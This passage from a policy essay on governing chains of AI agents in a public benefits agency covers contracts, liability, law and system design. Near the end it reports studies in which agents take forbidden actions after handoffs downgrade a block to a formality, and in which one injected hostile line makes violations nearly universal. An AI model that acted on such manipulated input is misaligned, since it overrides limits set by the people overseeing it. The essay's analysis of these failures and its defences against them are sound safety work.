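- testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability
- operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight

Only "multi-agent stability" is explicitly about groups of agents, and it is still a research topic. An auditor could already check whether the agency limits each agent's permissions, but would struggle to find an accepted test of whether agents from five organisations remain stable together. The *Singapore Consensus* also finds that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single one of these can ensure that an agent is reliable.

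The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) deals more directly with chains of agents. The DRCF is a forum of four UK regulators, covering data protection, financial services, communications and competition. The paper is a basis for discussion rather than a statement of policy, and it suggests mapping multi-agent systems and setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

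The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, has the broadest scope. It recommends standard agent identities, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability, insurance and procurement standards. These proposals address the right problem, but most need institutions that do not yet exist.

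Guidance can still have some legal effect. A court deciding whether the agency took reasonable care might ask why it ignored advice from its own government's security agency. The agency can also make guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

### Contracts and agreements between agencies

| Term | What the agency might require | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The inputs and model version behind each score, kept for two years | A tribunal can see why the score was high |
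| Joint tests | 300 invented claims through the whole chain every quarter | The organisations can find words they interpret differently |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for another 90 | The agency can test the new version and go back if it fails |
| Incidents | A report within 72 hours, with dates and affected claims | The agency can reopen wrong decisions |
| Liability | Payment for harm that the supplier's faults cause | The supplier has a financial reason to prevent faults |
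| Exit | The right to leave after a serious fault, with all records | The agency is not stuck with a bad system |

The contractor also needs matching agreements with its own suppliers. If the company that provides its language model can replace the model with a week's notice, the contractor cannot promise the agency 30 days' notice. According to a summary by PubKGroup, a June 2026 draft contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, passed the relevant duties down to subcontractors. The draft also defined roles for the developer, operator, integrator and service provider, and required notice of incidents within 72 hours.

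In the autumn, the GSA issued a revised clause, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, that focuses on protecting government data. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that the GSA also cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which critics had found unworkable. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the revision a significant improvement but warned that officials could still interpret this wording politically. The wording is also too vague for a benefits agency, which would need to specify an error rate, how to measure it and what happens if it is exceeded.

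Liability clauses often cover less of a loss than they appear to. Suppose a fault in the fraud model leads to 4,000 wrongful refusals, and each person loses £500 a month for six months, a total of £12 million. If the contract caps the contractor's liability at £2 million, taxpayers or the claimants bear the remaining £10 million. A higher cap would raise the price and might deter small suppliers, but the agency should at least compare the cap with the harm a plausible fault could cause.

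Agreements between public bodies are often memoranda of understanding that no court will enforce, and a fine paid by the health service to the benefits agency would only move public money around. These agreements therefore need a practical way to resolve disputes. An agreement could name a senior official on each side who must respond within two days, and allow the agency to stop relying on the summaries until the officials agree. Its terms should be public where possible, because the claimant is not a party to it and may otherwise never learn that the health service had promised to search every region.

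A right to exit a contract is valuable only if the agency can move the work to another provider or do it itself. The DRCF warns that AI agents may lock customers in to one provider, and an agency with few caseworkers left could not easily take the work back.

### Is existing law enough?

The DRCF regulators agree that existing UK regimes cover AI agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. There is a good case for this view. The SCHUFA ruling applied a 2016 law to a division of labour that the law did not mention. Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary social security law, and an AI statute might not have made officials heed their lawyers. New legislation can also take effect late, as the postponement of the AI Act's duties shows. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests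 that weak incentives are at least as serious a problem as missing rules.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact. The DRCF partly agrees, accepting that cascading errors and limited transparency make it harder to establish who is responsible, and that a network can behave harmfully even if each agent in it appears harmless.

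The disability claim supports both positions. Existing law lets a tribunal award the claimant her benefit, but only if she appeals, and her win does not help the next person whose clinic is missing from the summary.

It is too early to write a complete new set of rules for multi-agent systems, because the methods for testing them are immature. A narrower duty would fill much of the gap by requiring the body that signs a decision to identify every agent that contributed to it, test those agents together and obtain the records needed to explain the result. The US and Canadian governments could introduce much of this duty by revising their instructions to agencies. In the EU and the UK, regulators could recommend it now, but making it binding would probably require legislation.

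Even this duty would not cover the claimant's assistant, because the agency has no contract with the assistant's provider. Consumer law may give her a claim against a company that sold her a defective assistant, but the company's terms might limit what she can recover. The agency would still have to correct a refusal based on the assistant's mistake, so it should give her a chance to fix the form before it decides.

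## Design choices that make a system easier to trust

Letting claimants correct their forms before the agency decides prevents mistakes that testing and review would otherwise have to find. An agency can make many such design choices before it buys anything, starting with whether each task needs an AI agent.

### When to do without agents

An agent is most useful when nobody can list the steps of a task in advance. The first principle in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for US state and local agencies, is to have a clear purpose and a measure of success. Under this principle, the benefits agency would have to name something an agent does better than a fixed workflow, ordinary software or an officer. Of the tasks public bodies and the contractor gave to agents, only the search for medical evidence clearly passes this test.

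| Task | Redesigned version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Ordinary software checks the form; a language model may suggest entries for the claimant to confirm | The agency knows in advance what it needs |
| Medical evidence | An AI agent that can read records but not change them | Each letter may point to another clinic |
| Fraud scoring | A statistical model that produces a score | There are no steps to plan |
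| Drafting | A fixed workflow: software calculates the amount, and a language model writes the reasons | The steps are the same for every claim |
| Refusal | An officer | It needs judgement and legal authority |

The agency would lose little by using fewer agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds that when all the agents in a team use the same model, one model playing every role in turn matches or slightly beats the team at much lower cost. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reports that a multi-agent workflow can improve accuracy on one benchmark and still do worse across a wider range of tasks. But the agency shouldn't merge all five tasks into one agent, because that agent would need access to the health service's records, the contractor's data and the agency's own files at once.

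Some claims are too rare to automate. Suppose 200 people a year claim for injuries they suffered abroad, and officers take an hour to decide each claim. That is 200 hours of work a year. Checking the results of a 3,000-claim trial at the same pace would take 3,000 hours, as long as officers would spend deciding these claims for 15 years.

Ordinary software can also be unlawful, as Robodebt was, but a lawyer can at least read its rules in advance.

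### An empty field stops the claim

Reid and colleagues illustrate structured handoffs with an employee who asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes on the request in prose, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the handoff has fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent finds them empty and asks for the missing details. Such gaps are common. *AgentAsk* (2025), which draws on 824 annotated cases, attributes 29.1% of handoff errors to missing data and 27.3% to ambiguous references.

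In the redesigned benefit system, the request to the health service has a row for every place of treatment on the claimant's form. Each row must come back with one of four answers: records attached, searched and nothing found, no permission to search, or no reply. For the woman with the spinal injury, the pain clinic's row comes back marked "no permission to search". The software stops the claim, and the agency asks her for permission or copies of the letters. The reply needs these explicit options because a language model that has to fill every field may invent an entry.

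This change would catch the missing clinic, but not a clinic that she forgot to list or a false report that a search found nothing. The summary also needs fields for the legal criteria, such as how long she can stand, with the doctor's own sentence beside each answer. These would keep the drafting workflow from relying on the word "stable" alone, though the doctor's letter might be out of date.

Experiments suggest that structured fields alone may not be enough. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented tasks in which one agent passed a user's requirements to others, and the group then chose a set of values. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the final choice broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free-text handoffs and 56.2% with structured ones. When the first agent had to list each requirement in a form that ordinary code could check, the rate fell to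 14.6%.

However, the system succeeded in 43.8% of runs with or without the code check, and with the check it declined to act in 39.6%. If the benefit system stopped that often, about 630 claims a day would need a person's attention. Two other models seldom broke requirements with plain structured handoffs (2.8% and 8.3%). Adding the check raised those rates to 11.1% and 16.7% because the first agent sometimes listed a requirement wrongly. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list, no violations got through. The benefits agency should therefore check drafts against the form that the claimant confirmed rather than a model's summary of it.

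Handoffs can also turn an instruction to stop into a suggestion. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval, the handoff calls the approval a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. With weakened handoffs like this, agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Telling agents to check for authorisation before acting reduced the rate to between 0 and 1.6%, but left the misleading handoff in place for the next reader.

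The benefits agency should use both remedies. The file would record that a refusal is blocked because the clinic's letters are missing, that the claimant or the clinic can supply them, and that the agency should ask the claimant for them in the meantime. The letter service would separately reject any refusal that is still blocked. If nobody replies within ten working days, an officer decides what to do, so the claim never closes automatically.

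### Less data, and a score that cannot refuse

The contractor's fraud model may need dates and payment history, but not a diagnosis. Asking an agent to be discreet is weak protection, as Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) show in *Facts Without Rules*. In their tests, summaries kept private facts but often weakened or dropped the limits on using them, particularly when the summaries were capped at 25 words. When the limit was vague, such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 73% of cases. Explicit limits reduced disclosure to under 15% in all three models tested. A correct list of permitted recipients prevented disclosure in all 48 runs on each of the two main models, but a deliberately corrupted list led to 44 disclosures in 48 runs.

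The agency should therefore have a person check the list of permitted recipients and have software enforce it. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving agents placeholders instead of real values. An agent would handle a label for the claimant's date of birth, and separate software would insert the date only for a permitted recipient. These measures would keep the diagnosis out of the contractor's files, but the contractor might still guess it from the pattern of appointments.

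The agency's policy already lets a high fraud score trigger checks but not a refusal, and the redesign makes the software enforce this. A high score opens an inquiry, in which a small team asks the claimant about anything suspicious, such as the apparent gap in her treatment. The software withholds the score from both the drafting workflow and the officer who decides the claim, and a refusal can cite only what the inquiry found. An inquiry still open after ten working days goes to a senior officer, who must justify more time or close it.

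This design prevents the agency from treating a score as proof. The model can still flag people in certain postcodes more often, so the agency has to compare inquiry rates between groups. The design is justified by engineering judgement and the legal risk of relying on scores, not by a measured reduction in wrongful refusals.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

The model that drafts a decision should not also approve it. The approver should be able to block a draft but not rewrite it, because nobody would have checked the rewritten version.

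Ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible. Chen and colleagues compared code with an AI checker on 61 bad decisions that Qwen3-8B had made under attack. The code caught 78.7% of them and the AI checker caught 59.0%, and the code raised fewer false alarms. In the benefit system, code can compare each draft with the original claim to check whether it addresses every condition and place of treatment and uses the right payment rate. This would catch a clinic's name that got lost between two steps, but not unsound reasoning about a spinal injury.

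A language model could help with that, preferably one that did not write the draft. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking by a model from a different family helped more than self-checking or checking within a family. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, but few benefit claims resemble those tasks.

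Other evidence suggests that a different family adds less protection than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it raised shared errors from 8.4% to 8.9%.

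The formula shows why the checker's accuracy matters so much. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces it to 2.9%.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues because the two studies tested different tasks. Lu and colleagues had models check solutions that other models had produced, while Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers weaker evidence, from 150 errors planted in code and documents. When the model that wrote the material and a different model each reviewed it once, they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% when the original model reviewed it twice. But the mixed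 pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the advantage may have come from that model's ability. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also found that the strength of a team's members mattered more than their variety. The agency should first look for the checker that is most accurate on the agency's own old claims. If two candidates are about equally good, it should choose the one from a different model family.

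#### Independent answers before discussion

The checker should reach its own recommendation from the evidence before it sees the draft. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces with usable answers in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before discussion, at least one model dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

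Asking the models to look again, without showing them any other answers, produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. The agency should therefore save each model's first recommendation and send disagreements straight to an officer. The 291 pieces were easier than average, so the exact figures may not apply to difficult claims, but *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous errors. Independent answers would expose a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that both make, such as misreading a doctor's letter in the same way.

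### Refusals wait and awards go ahead

The redesigned system keeps the full reviews of draft refusals, the random checks on awards and the one-day delay before refusal letters are sent. A full award goes ahead the same day if every required field is complete and the law allows software to grant it. An officer also reviews any award below the amount claimed, because it is partly a refusal. Without this rule, an award of £1 a week could go through without review.

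Refusals and awards have different rules because a wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to pay for food or rent, while the agency can usually afford a mistaken payment. But Robodebt showed how much harm an agency can do when it tries to recover money later. Fast awards are therefore safe for claimants only if the agency agrees not to reclaim payments from people who answered its questions honestly.

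Reid and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for deals between companies' agents. In their example, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to spend more than the new limit. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel.

The benefits agency can apply the same idea by leaving the steps that are hardest to undo until last. It would tell the housing agency about a suspected fraud only after an officer had confirmed it, which would prevent most false flags from spreading. It would save a copy of the case file before each step, so staff could return to the last correct version. It would also keep paying existing recipients while it reassessed them.

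Delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for errors. If a faulty update produced hundreds of strange refusals, someone would probably notice within a day, but a single plausible refusal would go unnoticed and arrive a day later. These recommendations rest on engineering judgement, since Reid and colleagues report no measured effects for cooling-off periods or rollback.

### A manual service that still works

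Claimants should be able to reach a person at any time, not only when the computers fail. The manual service should use the same form and legal test as the automated one, so that a claim can move between them without starting again.

During a failure, the agency could decide only about 15% of the usual number of claims by hand. Its 28 review officers and the 13 officers who normally decide claims from scratch could together handle about 246 claims a day, at an hour each. The agency needs to decide in advance whose claims to handle first, such as those of people who are dying or have no other income, and which other claimants will get provisional payments.

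The agency should also practise running the manual service by switching off the automated system for a day every few months. An exercise might reveal, before a real failure, that officers no longer have passwords for the hospital's records. The manual service lets the agency keep making decisions when the agents stop, but it does not detect errors in decisions the agents have already made.

### Agents that claimants bring with them

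The agency must also design for assistants it did not choose. PA Consulting's *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?* reports that AI is already making submissions to public services more numerous, longer and more complex. The effort of applying used to limit demand, and that limit is disappearing. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. Some of the increase is welcome because it comes from people who would previously have given up on money they were entitled to. The agency should therefore prepare to handle more claims instead of trying to discourage them.

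A system can start by setting limits per claimant instead of per assistant. Each person would have one open claim, and a second submission would update it. An assistant that files for 20,000 people might belong to a popular charity, but 20,000 submissions for one person would be a fault or an attack. The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to only about 17,000 people.

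Each claimant would also confirm the decisive facts with her own login, so a company could not confirm them in bulk for its customers. After a rule change, the agency could identify who benefits and reassess them automatically, which would remove the reason for thousands of assistants to file on the same morning.

There are two main ways to connect with outside assistants:

| | Narrow interface | Shared voluntary standards |
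|---|---|---|
| What an assistant can do | Fill in fixed fields, attach evidence and check progress | Prove whom it represents and use many services in the same way |
| Who has to build it | The agency | Agencies, assistant providers and issuers of credentials |
| Protection against bad assistants | Few available actions, so less scope for damage | Little against those that do not take part |
| Main weakness | Unusual cases may not fit the fields | The infrastructure is immature |

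*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should make their data and digital identity systems usable by outside agents, and that agents inside government should pass only unusual cases to people. Opening these systems could spare claimants from filling in the same details for every public body. But the white paper excludes AI safety from its scope, and escalating only unusual cases works only if the system recognises them, whereas the claim with the missing clinic looked complete.

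According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for agents' credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Even with such an issuer, an AI assistant that doesn't identify itself could still use the website intended for people.

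The agency should start with the narrow interface because it can build that alone and use it with any assistant. It can add shared credentials later to prove whom an assistant represents. A free-text box and a telephone number would help people whose circumstances do not fit the fields.

### Where good design choices conflict

Review slows decisions. If 10% of claims stopped for missing evidence and each waited five working days, 800 people would be waiting at any time. To reduce that number, the agency can record how often each required field changes a decision. If a field stops 50 claims a day and almost never affects the result, the agency should make it optional.

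Using several different models means more testing. If the agency used three models and each changed four times a year, it would have to retest the whole chain 12 times a year instead of four. But if it used one model everywhere, a single bad update could affect intake, drafting and checking at once. A reasonable compromise is to use one model for intake and drafting and another for checking, and to avoid updating both in the same week.

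Full logs conflict with privacy. A log that contains only placeholders and search results can show that nobody searched the pain clinic, but anyone investigating a dispute over the word "stable" needs the doctor's actual words. The required fields can also reveal private information. If a row is marked "psychiatric clinic: no permission to search", the agency learns that the claimant may have been a psychiatric patient. The request should therefore list only places that treated the condition in the claim.

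Tight limits can make a system less useful. In another test, Chen and colleagues added one hostile line to the user's request before the first agent listed the requirements. With the model gemma-4-12b, violations rose from 16.7% to 97.2%. Digital signatures did not help, because the attack corrupted the list before the system signed it. A stricter filter blocked all the bad decisions that such attacks had caused, but it also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers based the filter on the templates used for these attacks, so it might do worse against new attacks.

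Even at the lowest of those refusal rates, the filter would block about 44,000 of the agency's 400,000 claims a year. The agency should therefore send every blocked claim to an officer and count any valid claim that nobody picks up as a wrongful refusal.
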